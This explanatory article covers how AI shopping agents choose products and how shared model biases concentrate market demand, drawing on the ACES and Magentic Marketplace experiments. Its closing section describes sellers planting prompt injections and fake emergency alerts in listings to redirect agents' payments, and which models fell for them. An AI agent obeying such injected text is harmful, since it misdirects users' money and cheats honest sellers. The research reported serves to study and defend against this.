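# Collective dynamics when many AI agents buy and recommend on behalf of users

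## How AI agents choose products, and why their choices affect one another

AI shopping agents are programs that look for products on a user's behalf. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text and also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some agents only recommend products, while others also buy them. Both kinds choose mostly by reading text, much of which comes from the companies whose products they are comparing.

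If one agent picks a poor kettle, it affects only one user. But when millions of people shop through a handful of AI systems, a quirk those systems share can shift sales across a whole market, and sellers who notice it will adapt their product descriptions and prices to it. Economists and computer scientists study these effects using game theory, experiments on commercial AI systems, and simulated marketplaces.

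Research on this subject predates language models. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart analysed markets in which programs called "shopbots" compare prices across online shops and programs called "pricebots" automatically reset a shop's prices. In their simulations, some simple pricebots fell into repeated price wars.

### From request to payment

For about thirty years, people looked for products online by typing keywords, scanning a ranked list of links and deciding for themselves. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to "delegated decision-making", in which the user states a goal in ordinary language and software does the searching, the comparing and sometimes the buying.

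Suppose a user asks for a quiet kettle under $60 that will arrive by Friday. The user hasn't mentioned size or colour, or said whether they would consider a much better kettle at $65. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the problem to writing a contract, because nobody can spell out in advance what they would want in every case. The agent has to fill the gaps or ask, and agents often do this badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports on a trial in which Visa sent 22 personal AI agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

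The agent next turns the request into searches. It may query a web search engine, a shop's search box or a product feed, which is a file of names, prices, stock levels and descriptions that a seller uploads. Rothschild and colleagues call the systems that find and rank the candidates the "discovery layer". The agent cannot choose a kettle that these systems leave out.

The retrieved texts then go into the model's context, the stretch of text that a model processes at one time. Several people with different interests have written what is in it:

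- The user wrote the request.
- The company that runs the agent wrote standing instructions, which users generally do not see.
- The seller wrote the listing, meaning the text and data that present a product to buyers and their agents. A seller agent, an AI system that writes listings, sets prices or negotiates for a seller, may have done this instead.
- Customers, journalists and websites that earn commission on sales wrote the reviews and buying guides.

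The agent cannot run the kettle to hear how loud it is. If the kettle is listed as "whisper-quiet", the agent has to judge the noise from that phrase, any reviews, and its general knowledge of kettles.

The model uses this material to choose a product, and usually gives reasons. Because it processes the candidates together, the wording of one listing can affect whether it chooses a rival product. The order of the candidates can also affect its choice. Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list or on a page.

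A recommender is an AI assistant or AI search engine that names products but leaves the purchase to the user, who can still open the links, read the reviews and go elsewhere. A buyer agent chooses or purchases the product for the user. Rothschild and colleagues point out that older kinds of search kept users close enough to the underlying information to catch errors and manipulation themselves. A recommender weakens that check because it shows only a few of the many options, and a buyer agent can remove it. The distinction is not always clear in practice. For instance, customers of the American chain Target can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product suggestions and buy the products in a single checkout.

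Payment is the last step. OpenAI launched a system for it in November 2026, described in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves them with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token that stands in for the card, with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real details. This protects the card well but does less to check the agent's choice, because the user reviews only the product the agent picked and not the ones it passed over. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely and set only limits on spending, categories or time periods.

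### How widely people use them

By late 2026, many people take product advice from AI, but few let it buy for them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that many of them research products with it, but gives no number for the second claim. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a figure from the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, that 59% of consumers planned to use AI for their winter shopping. Wahba reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

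Traffic figures point the same way. The software company Adobe, which measures visits to American online shops, counts the people who click through from an AI service. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that this traffic was 91% higher on Cyber Monday 2026, the big online sales day after Thanksgiving, than a year earlier. These visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, compared with 17% more often the year before. One likely reason is that people who arrive from an assistant have already compared products there, in which case the recommender has settled much of the choice before they reach the shop. But AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites. Click counts also miss anyone who reads a recommendation and then types in the shop's address, so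 they probably understate the influence of recommenders, and we can learn almost nothing from them about buyer agents.

The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays this figure from the New York Times. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025, so the agents' orders equal about one dollar in every two thousand. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called shopping through agents "a three-month-old technology" and said that the people who use it seem to be coming back.

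Much of the attention has gone to two products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Muse is a free assistant that can operate a computer and act for its user. Meta hopes to cover Muse's running costs with fees on the purchases it makes. Dots are always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* lists them as part of the Plus and Pro subscriptions for adults in both Europe and the United States, but the wallet was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States.

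Companies that screen online orders and traffic for shops publish much higher growth rates. The fraud-prevention firm Forter, for example, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the 2026 Thanksgiving shopping week as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). It included only orders that an agent completed from finding the product to paying for it. Still, the multiple is hard to interpret without the starting number, which must have been tiny, and Forter has an interest in shops preparing for agents.

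Some sellers are keeping agents out. According to Constantin, Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets. But Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, which the consultancy Kearney estimates supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025.

### What ties the choices together

Many agents run on the same few models. OpenAI launched Dots on a single model, GPT-6 Astra, according to its *dots のご紹介* (2026), so users in Ohio and Osaka who ask their Dots for a kettle are asking the same system. Orders also seem to be concentrated. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw, according to a one-line summary in Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). This evidence is thin because it comes from one firm's network in one season, and the share may soon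 change because the market is so young.

Concentration matters because errors shared by many buyers don't cancel out. If 10,000 people choose independently between two equally good kettles at the same price, each may be swayed by something irrelevant, but the influences differ from person to person, and each kettle's sales will almost always be within about 150 of 5,000. If all 10,000 instead ask one model that favours the first kettle six times in ten because of a phrase in its listing, the first kettle sells about 6,000 and the second about 4,000. Adding more users doesn't even out the split, because the same error affects all their choices.

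Hadfield and Koh state that agents' mistakes do not affect market prices if each consumer is too small to move prices and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If either condition fails, prices may stop reflecting what people want. A producer would then make more of the product that agents favour and less of the one that buyers would have preferred. A widely used model may violate both conditions, because it makes the same errors for all its users and their combined orders resemble those of one very large buyer.

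The agents also draw on the same pool of text. Human shoppers learn about a product in different ways, such as handling it in a shop, asking a neighbour or owning the brand for years. Agents that retrieve a listing all get the same words from the same seller. If the seller changes a sentence, they all get the new one at the next search, whether it is true or false. Few people are in a position to notice, because most users never see the listings.

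Sellers respond to agents' choices. They can see which of their products agents order, and can ask an assistant a typical shopper's question to find out which brands it names. Some companies specialize in this, such as the startup Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands. Rothschild and colleagues expect firms to compete less for users' attention and more to be chosen by agents, which requires products that agents can interpret and compare. Some of this benefits everyone. For example, OpenAI published a playbook for businesses that covers uploading product feeds, and complete, current product data helps agents find the right product.

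Sellers can also use this opportunity in less helpful ways. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting content so that AI systems select or cite it more often, whether or not the rewriting adds information. Preference manipulation is seller-written content meant to make an AI system favour a product for reasons unrelated to its merit. Because many agents share the same model and read the same text, a phrase that sways a popular model can win a share of all the sales made through it, rather than the single sale won by swaying one human shopper. Tests of an agent on today's listings are therefore a poor guide to how well it will choose once sellers have rewritten them.

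### Some terms from economics

Game theory studies situations where the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, but two hotels in a small town can face the same dilemma.

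Suppose two hotels each earn $10,000 a month when neither advertises. Advertising costs $3,000 a month and, if only one hotel does it, draws $5,000 of business away from the other. The lone advertiser then earns $12,000 and its rival $5,000. If both advertise, neither draws business away and each earns $7,000. A hotel therefore earns more by advertising if its rival doesn't ($12,000 instead of $10,000) and also if its rival does ($7,000 instead of $5,000). So both advertise, and each earns $3,000 less than if neither had. Sellers deciding whether to manipulate AI agents can face the same incentives.

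An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, so driving on the right is an equilibrium, as driving on the left would be. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. The two advertising hotels are also in equilibrium. In some models, so are sellers whose prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

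An externality is an effect of someone's action on people who had no part in the decision. A textbook example is smoke from a workshop that dirties the washing at the laundry next door. The workshop's owner does not pay for the laundry's extra soap and so has little reason to burn less coal.

Consumer welfare is the value that buyers receive minus what they pay, summed over the market. If one person values a kettle at $50 and another values it at $40, and both pay $30, consumer welfare is $20 plus $10, or $30. If an agent instead buys the second person a different $30 kettle that they value at only $25, that person loses $5 and the total falls to $15.

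A biased agent does not always lower this sum, because its bias can change prices too. Hadfield and Koh point to a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which distorted AI choices reduce market prices, and buyers can be better off overall despite the agents' mistakes. Agents that care too much about price, for instance, might buy some people a worse kettle than they wanted but also force every seller to charge less.

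## How the choices of a few models add up to market demand

An agent can reshape a market even if it chooses sensibly for every user. Suppose two similar staplers cost the same, and one is rated 4.7 stars and the other 4.6. For a user who asked only for a stapler, the 4.7-star one is a reasonable purchase. Human shoppers would split between the two, because some know the brand, some like the colour and some never look at ratings. If 1,000 people instead use copies of a model that always picks the higher-rated product, none of them will get the 4.6-star stapler. But if its rating rose slightly, to just above 4.7, it could get all 1,000 sales.

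### How much shared errors matter

Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers has a 10% chance of buying the wrong product. If they err independently, they will make about 100 errors in total. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9.5, so the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If the shoppers are instead copies of one model that all err together, they have a 90% chance of making no errors and a 10% chance of making 1,000. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300.

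Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Let n be the number of shoppers, p each one's chance of an error, and ρ the correlation between any two shoppers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation for 1,000 shoppers from 9.5 errors to about 95. A bigger market does little to reduce this variation as a share of orders. With a million shoppers, the standard deviation would be 300 errors, or 0.03% of all orders, if errors were independent, but about 95,000, or 9.5% of orders, with a correlation of 0.1.

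Researchers know little about how large this correlation is for purchases. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes the effect on total demand as underexplored, but gives reasons to expect agents to behave alike: leading models learn from largely overlapping texts, have similar designs and are trained in related ways to be helpful and safe. It also cites early studies in which language models made more uniform choices than people. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, from the data company Toloka, reports that models from rival labs failed the same tasks in the same way, and that retrying produced the same wrong answer. Those were office tasks, though, and shopping errors may be less alike.

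The number of models in wide use matters too. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's market share at around 79% and Google Gemini's at 12%. If each company's assistant ran on a single model, and different companies' models erred independently, errors would average out only as well as they would among about 1.6 equally popular models (1 / (0.79² + 0.12²)). This is only a rough guide, because the shares date from March 2026, before OpenAI launched Dots, and ChatGPT offers more than one model.

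Copies of a model do not always give the same answer. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports that when ChatGPT received the same query again, it was highly consistent in only 12.1% of cases. The average overlap between answers was 27.8%, measured as the number of items two answers share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five products with two in common would score 25%. These results suggest that 1,000 copies of a model would not all buy the same stapler. But the copies could still share a bias, just as 1,000 people who roll copies of the same loaded die get different numbers but too many sixes. To predict demand, researchers need to know how often the model picks each product.

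### The ACES experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to measure this. They stocked it with real products in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers, fitness watches and washing machines. Its page shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent gets a generic request, sees a screenshot of the page and picks one product. It cannot scroll, open reviews or learn anything about the user, so the experiment tests only the choice, not the browsing that comes before it.

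The researchers first ran each category 1,000 times, changing only where the products appeared on the page. The fraction of runs in which a model picks a product is what the product's market share would be if every buyer used that model. Demand was often concentrated on a few products, and some products got no sales. The favourites also differed between models, so the best-selling toothpaste in such a market depends partly on which assistant people use.

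To find out what drives the choices, the researchers then varied position, price, rating and number of reviews at random. They also handed out three tags at random: "Sponsored", a scarcity tag, and "Overall Pick", which signals an endorsement by the shop. Because chance decided which product got which treatment, differences in sales reveal the effect of the treatment itself. The researchers summarised these effects with a conditional logit model, in which each product gets a score:

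score = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × ln(reviews) + c × rating + a constant for the product

The probability that a model chooses a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. The main experiment covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each. For Claude Sonnet 4, the price coefficient a was −1.62, which means that a 1% higher price reduces the sales of a product with a small share by about 1.6%. For a product that a model chooses 10% of the time, the table shows the new share after a single change. The rows for price and reviews were calculated from the estimated coefficients.

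| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models responded in a sensible direction to price, ratings and reviews, but the sizes of the effects differed a lot. The shop's own endorsement quadrupled the product's share with Gemini 2.5 Flash and doubled it with GPT-4.1. A shop that endorses products would therefore have considerable power over what agents buy.

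Position had a large effect, although it is unrelated to quality when the order is random. All three models favoured the top row. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, GPT-4.1 also favoured the left of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

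An advantage in the score can also be expressed as the price increase that would cancel it out. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score. Dividing by 1.62 gives 0.65, and e to the power 0.65 is 1.92, so a seller with the tag could charge 92% more and keep its share. The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving from the bottom row to the top was worth roughly a doubling of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sponsored place can therefore still benefit the seller, since the better position may easily outweigh the penalty for the sponsored tag.

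Many shops may soon send agents plain data instead of web pages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a text-only list. Position still mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring the first product on the list and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When told to put price first, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, but some position bias remained.

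#### When the model or the listing changes

A model update can shift market shares even if no seller changes anything. In one of the study's simplest tests, eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o picked that listing 28% of the time, and its successor GPT-4.1 picked it 85% of the time. If everyone in a market had used OpenAI's model, the update would have tripled that seller's share. Claude's rate of picking it fell from 93% with Sonnet 3.7 to 71% with Sonnet 4. Some of the models that failed such tests overlooked the difference. Others identified the better offer but rejected it, for instance in favor of the "standard" price.

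Models have generally become better at such simple comparisons. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it 64% of the time, and Sonnet 4 almost never did. An update that corrects an error is good for users, but a seller who relied on the old behaviour will lose sales as suddenly as if the update had introduced an error.

Sellers can also change market shares by rewriting their product descriptions. The researchers recorded each model's choices over 200 runs and randomly picked one product that had some sales. They then gave a seller agent the screenshot, the product's features and all the market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal more to the buyer agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. When they repeated the same 200 runs with the new description, the product's share rose by an average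 of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect varied widely around these averages. In 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, it raised the share by between 9 and 24 points, including 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1. A rewrite costs almost nothing, so it is well worth trying for a one-in-four chance of such a gain. However, the experiment let only one seller rewrite, and the gains could shrink or disappear if all sellers did.

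### Position bias in newer models

The main ACES experiment used models from 2025 and switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering. Besbes and colleagues report the same broad pattern in a later round with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects varied between models, and the models chose sponsored products less often and products with the shop's endorsement much more often.

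The search-optimisation firm DEJAN tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by having it choose between pairs of web pages. When the pages were nearly identical, the model picked the one it saw first in 69% of 24,445 votes, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Reasoning lowered this only to 66.8%. On full-length pages about different businesses, the rate was 92.4% without reasoning and 74.7% with it. The model was choosing sources to quote rather than products to buy, and it had written the pages itself, so the exact percentages may not carry over to shopping.

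Agents do have one advantage over people, which is that they look at more listings. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared human field data with 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models at varying levels of reasoning. The agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, but the drop was smaller than for people. They inspected listings in the middle least, a pattern that people did not show. An agent may therefore give a product at the bottom of the page a fairer chance than a person would, while a product halfway down may lose out. But an agent that has looked at every listing can still favour the first one when it chooses. A related tendency, called first-proposal bias, leads agents to accept the first offer when offers arrive one after another.

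### What one sentence in a listing is worth

Market shares measure only roughly how strongly a phrase affects an agent. If two phrases each make a product win nearly every comparison, they look equally powerful, even if one would still work at a much higher price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore measured the effect in money. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, with a sentence added to the description of one. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, and recorded how often the model still chose it. The price equivalent of the sentence is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time.

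The experiment tested seven models on headphones and coffee machines in 113,472 trials. At each price, the product with the extra sentence came first in half the trials, and each product in the pair had the sentence equally often. This kept position bias, or a general preference for one of the two products, from being mistaken for an effect of the wording.

When prices were equal, GPT-4o always picked headphones described as "our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". This sentence was worth as much as a 12.9% price difference, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A neutral factual sentence also won nearly every trial at equal prices, but a 2% premium cancelled its advantage. Ranking phrases by win rate can put them in the wrong order. At equal prices, "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of the time but was worth 1.6%, while a claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product won 72% of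 the time but was worth 22.3%.

The table shows price equivalents for headphones. Jev is an unusual model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | "Recommended by audio experts" | Few left in stock | 9 out of 10 keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
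| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

Some of these premiums may be justified, because 10,000 sales are some evidence that a product is good. The premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is harder to defend, because the rival's description gave the same information by stating that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. GPT-4o also responded to whether an endorsement was relevant, so a recommendation by audio experts was worth almost nothing on a coffee machine.

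A sentence's price equivalent depends on how sensitive the model is to price as well as on how strongly the sentence influences its choice. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-endorsed headphones when prices were equal, but it was so sensitive to price that a 1.6% premium offset the endorsement. Amazon's Nova Micro bought the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. With some sentences it kept choosing the favoured product at more than double the price, which reflects its insensitivity to price more than the strength of the sentences.

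Suppose GPT-4o places 10,000 orders for headphones and only two matched models are on sale, at $130 each. If neither listing has extra wording, each seller gets about 5,000 orders. If one seller adds a sentence claiming its model is a best seller, it can charge $17 more and still get about 5,000 orders, which brings in an extra $85,000. The same sentence would bring in far less if Claude Sonnet placed the orders.

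Buecheler and colleagues also measured how large a price difference list position could offset. For models that were highly sensitive to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2%, far less than in ACES, where the top row was worth a doubling of price. A likely reason is that Buecheler and colleagues used two otherwise identical products, so even a small price difference gave the model a clear reason to choose one. The ACES products differed in many ways, which made any single difference in price less decisive. The screenshots in ACES may also have contributed, because position bias became almost absolute when Buecheler and colleagues showed models images.

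Each estimate rests on only six pairs of products per category, and different wordings of the request changed the premiums for strong sentences by up to about 8 points. The ranking of weak and strong claims is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. The study has the most data on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Human habits and specific requests

People also favour high-ranked and well-reviewed products, so it is unclear whether agents change anything. The price sensitivities in ACES were broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, and Wadi and Ma found that ranking had a smaller effect on inspection for agents than for humans. A bias that most people share doesn't cancel out in a human market either, so if everyone tends to click on the top result, the top seller gains.

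Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, argue that agents are nevertheless strongly biased, even without the limits on time and attention that partly explain why people rely on shortcuts. They varied prices, ratings and persuasive cues in a realistic web shop and found large, predictable shifts in agents' decisions. For total demand, the more important difference between people and agents is probably how their biases are distributed. Human shoppers have different tastes and habits, which change slowly, while a company can alter the behaviour of millions of agents in a day. However, ACES included no human shoppers, so it cannot show that people would have spread their purchases more widely in the same shop.

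Users can also make agents' choices more varied by asking for different things. If one person asks for a pink stapler and another asks for the cheapest, the same model will usually choose different staplers for them. Every recent model in ACES chose correctly when asked for a particular brand or a product within a budget, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 3.8% of requests for a colour. The concentration the researchers found came from generic requests, which left the model to decide what matters.

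The earlier example shows how much this could help. Suppose the 1,000 shoppers make four different kinds of request, 250 of each, and the model's errors coincide within each kind but are independent between kinds. The standard deviation of the total number of errors falls from 300 to 150. With 100 kinds of request and ten shoppers making each, it falls to 30, which is still about three times as high as for 1,000 people who make errors independently.

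Many requests leave several suitable products, and the model's habits then determine which one it picks. GPT-4o picked the first-listed product in 56% of all the trials on cues, but in about 65% of those where the wording gave it little guidance. Errors on different requests may also share a cause. A preference for the top row affects searches for both pink staplers and cheap staplers, so more varied requests don't average out that part of the error.

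## Search and matching when agents act for both sides

The agents in ACES had to choose from what was on the page. If sellers have agents too, a buyer agent can ask them questions, such as whether a caterer is free on Saturday and can cook without nuts. People can find this out by phone, but few would call thirty caterers. An agent can easily contact all thirty, so in principle it should find better matches. In simulations, agents find good matches when they start from a short list of suitable sellers, but do much worse when they have to find the sellers themselves.

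### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets where language models act for both customers and businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. Several businesses sell the right items, but only some of them have the extras, and prices differ.

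A purchase takes four steps:

1. The buyer agent searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, and their seller agents answer questions about items, prices and extras.
3. A seller agent sends a proposal that lists the items, quantities and prices.
4. The buyer agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Proposals arrive at different times, so the buyer agent can pay for the first one or wait for others.

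The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = V × F − P

A customer's utility is V × F − P, where V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and extra, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a table outside and a dish that costs $11 on average, so V is $22. Buying the dish for $10 from a restaurant with outdoor seating gives a utility of $12. Buying it for $9 from a restaurant without outdoor seating gives −$9, because F is 0 and the customer has still paid. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

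For comparison, the researchers calculated the welfare that four simple rules would produce. All four start from the businesses that sell the right items:

- Pick one at random.
- Pick the cheapest, ignoring the extras.
- Pick at random among those that also have the extras.
- Pick the cheapest of those that also have the extras, which is the best possible outcome.

The experiments used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with three smaller models that anyone can download (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B). Each experiment was run five times.

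### Finding the right sellers

In the "perfect search" condition, the buyer agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request, and only had to talk to them and choose. The best models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the optimum. Bansal and colleagues also name Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's web article *Magentic Marketplace* lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

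In the more realistic condition, the agent wrote its own query, and the search engine returned pages of ten results matched on menu items. The commercial models still did better than the first two rules. Neither of those rules takes the extras into account, so the models must have learned something useful by asking. But the models did not beat the third rule, which picks at random among the businesses that have everything the customer wants.

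Among the smaller models, gpt-oss-20b did better than GPT-4o in both conditions in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14B did badly in both because it often stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

#### The effect of more options

When the researchers raised the number of search results in the simulation from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell for every model they tested. A perfect agent could never lose by seeing more results, because it could ignore the extra ones. The table gives approximate figures from Microsoft for a market where the best possible welfare was about 2,200.

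| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

(Microsoft's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% drop that Bansal and colleagues report.)

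Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted nearly every business on the longer list of search results but still did worse than with three results. Claude Sonnet 4 contacted few businesses, and many of those did not sell what the customer wanted. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. Conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the model's context with irrelevant text. They also make the first proposals more likely to be poor, which matters because the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received.

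### The advantage of answering first

This first-proposal bias was the strongest effect in the study. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of the first proposal over later ones at 10 to 30 times. Microsoft gives these shares:

| Model | Accepted first proposal | Accepted second | Accepted third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
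| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The weakest bias appeared when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

The exact ratios are unreliable. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each row is probably based on only 15 purchases. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had accepted one more third proposal and one fewer first proposal, the ratio would have fallen from 13:1 to 6:1. But chance cannot explain a preference this strong in so many models.

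First-proposal bias differs from position bias because an agent sees a whole list at once but has to wait to compare proposals. A model that handles one task well may therefore fail at the other. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the last one in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. Position bias persists in some newer models, including the two small versions of GPT-5.4 in *Advertising to Agents* (2026).

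The bias toward the first proposal weakens the incentive to make good offers. Suppose one restaurant replies in a second and charges $14 for a meal, while another replies in three seconds and charges $10 for the same meal. If nine in ten agents accept the first proposal, the second restaurant would gain much more from replying faster than from charging less. The experiment did not measure how much cheaper a late offer would have to be to win, so the bias may be weaker when the first offer is clearly bad.

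#### Bargaining by newer models

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, aims to rule out first-proposal bias before measuring anything else. If a model takes the first offer regardless of what it is, its choices don't show how it weighs price against quality.

Newer models do bargain, but they gain little from it. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a buyer agent negotiates with a seller agent over one product. Each side has a secret price limit, and the seller always opens above the buyer's limit. The score is the share of the available gain that the buyer captures. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, there is $40 to divide. A deal at $98 gives the buyer $2 of that, for a score of 0.05.

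GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always reached a deal, but their scores were at or near zero. The test also measured whether the agents took sensible steps, such as gathering information and making counter-offers. GPT-4.1 failed to take such steps in 95% of the negotiations. The three newer models usually took them, but got a poor price in roughly 90% of cases. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best possible outcome raised its score by 0.12, which would be worth about $5 in the example.

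The buyer agents had only one seller, so they could not use a rival's offer as leverage. Competition between sellers might have given them better prices, but an agent that pays for the first proposal it receives gives up that leverage even when there are several sellers.

### Resistance to manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a business puts manipulative text in its description. Some versions used familiar sales tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which hides instructions to the AI in text it reads as data. The basic injection told agents always to choose the restaurant. The stronger one imitated an emergency alert and claimed that rivals were closed or under FBI investigation.

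These manipulation attempts had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but in the restaurant market the stronger prompt injection reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of a possible 3. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B were very vulnerable to prompt injection, which often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. Fake awards and invented reviews also won extra payments from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B.

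The experiment cannot show how sellers would respond to these differences between models, because nothing in the market changes over time. Businesses do not adjust their prices or descriptions, customers leave no reviews, and agents remember nothing from earlier purchases. The scoring is also simpler than real life, since a meal without the requested live music counts as worthless.

### Which seller to check first

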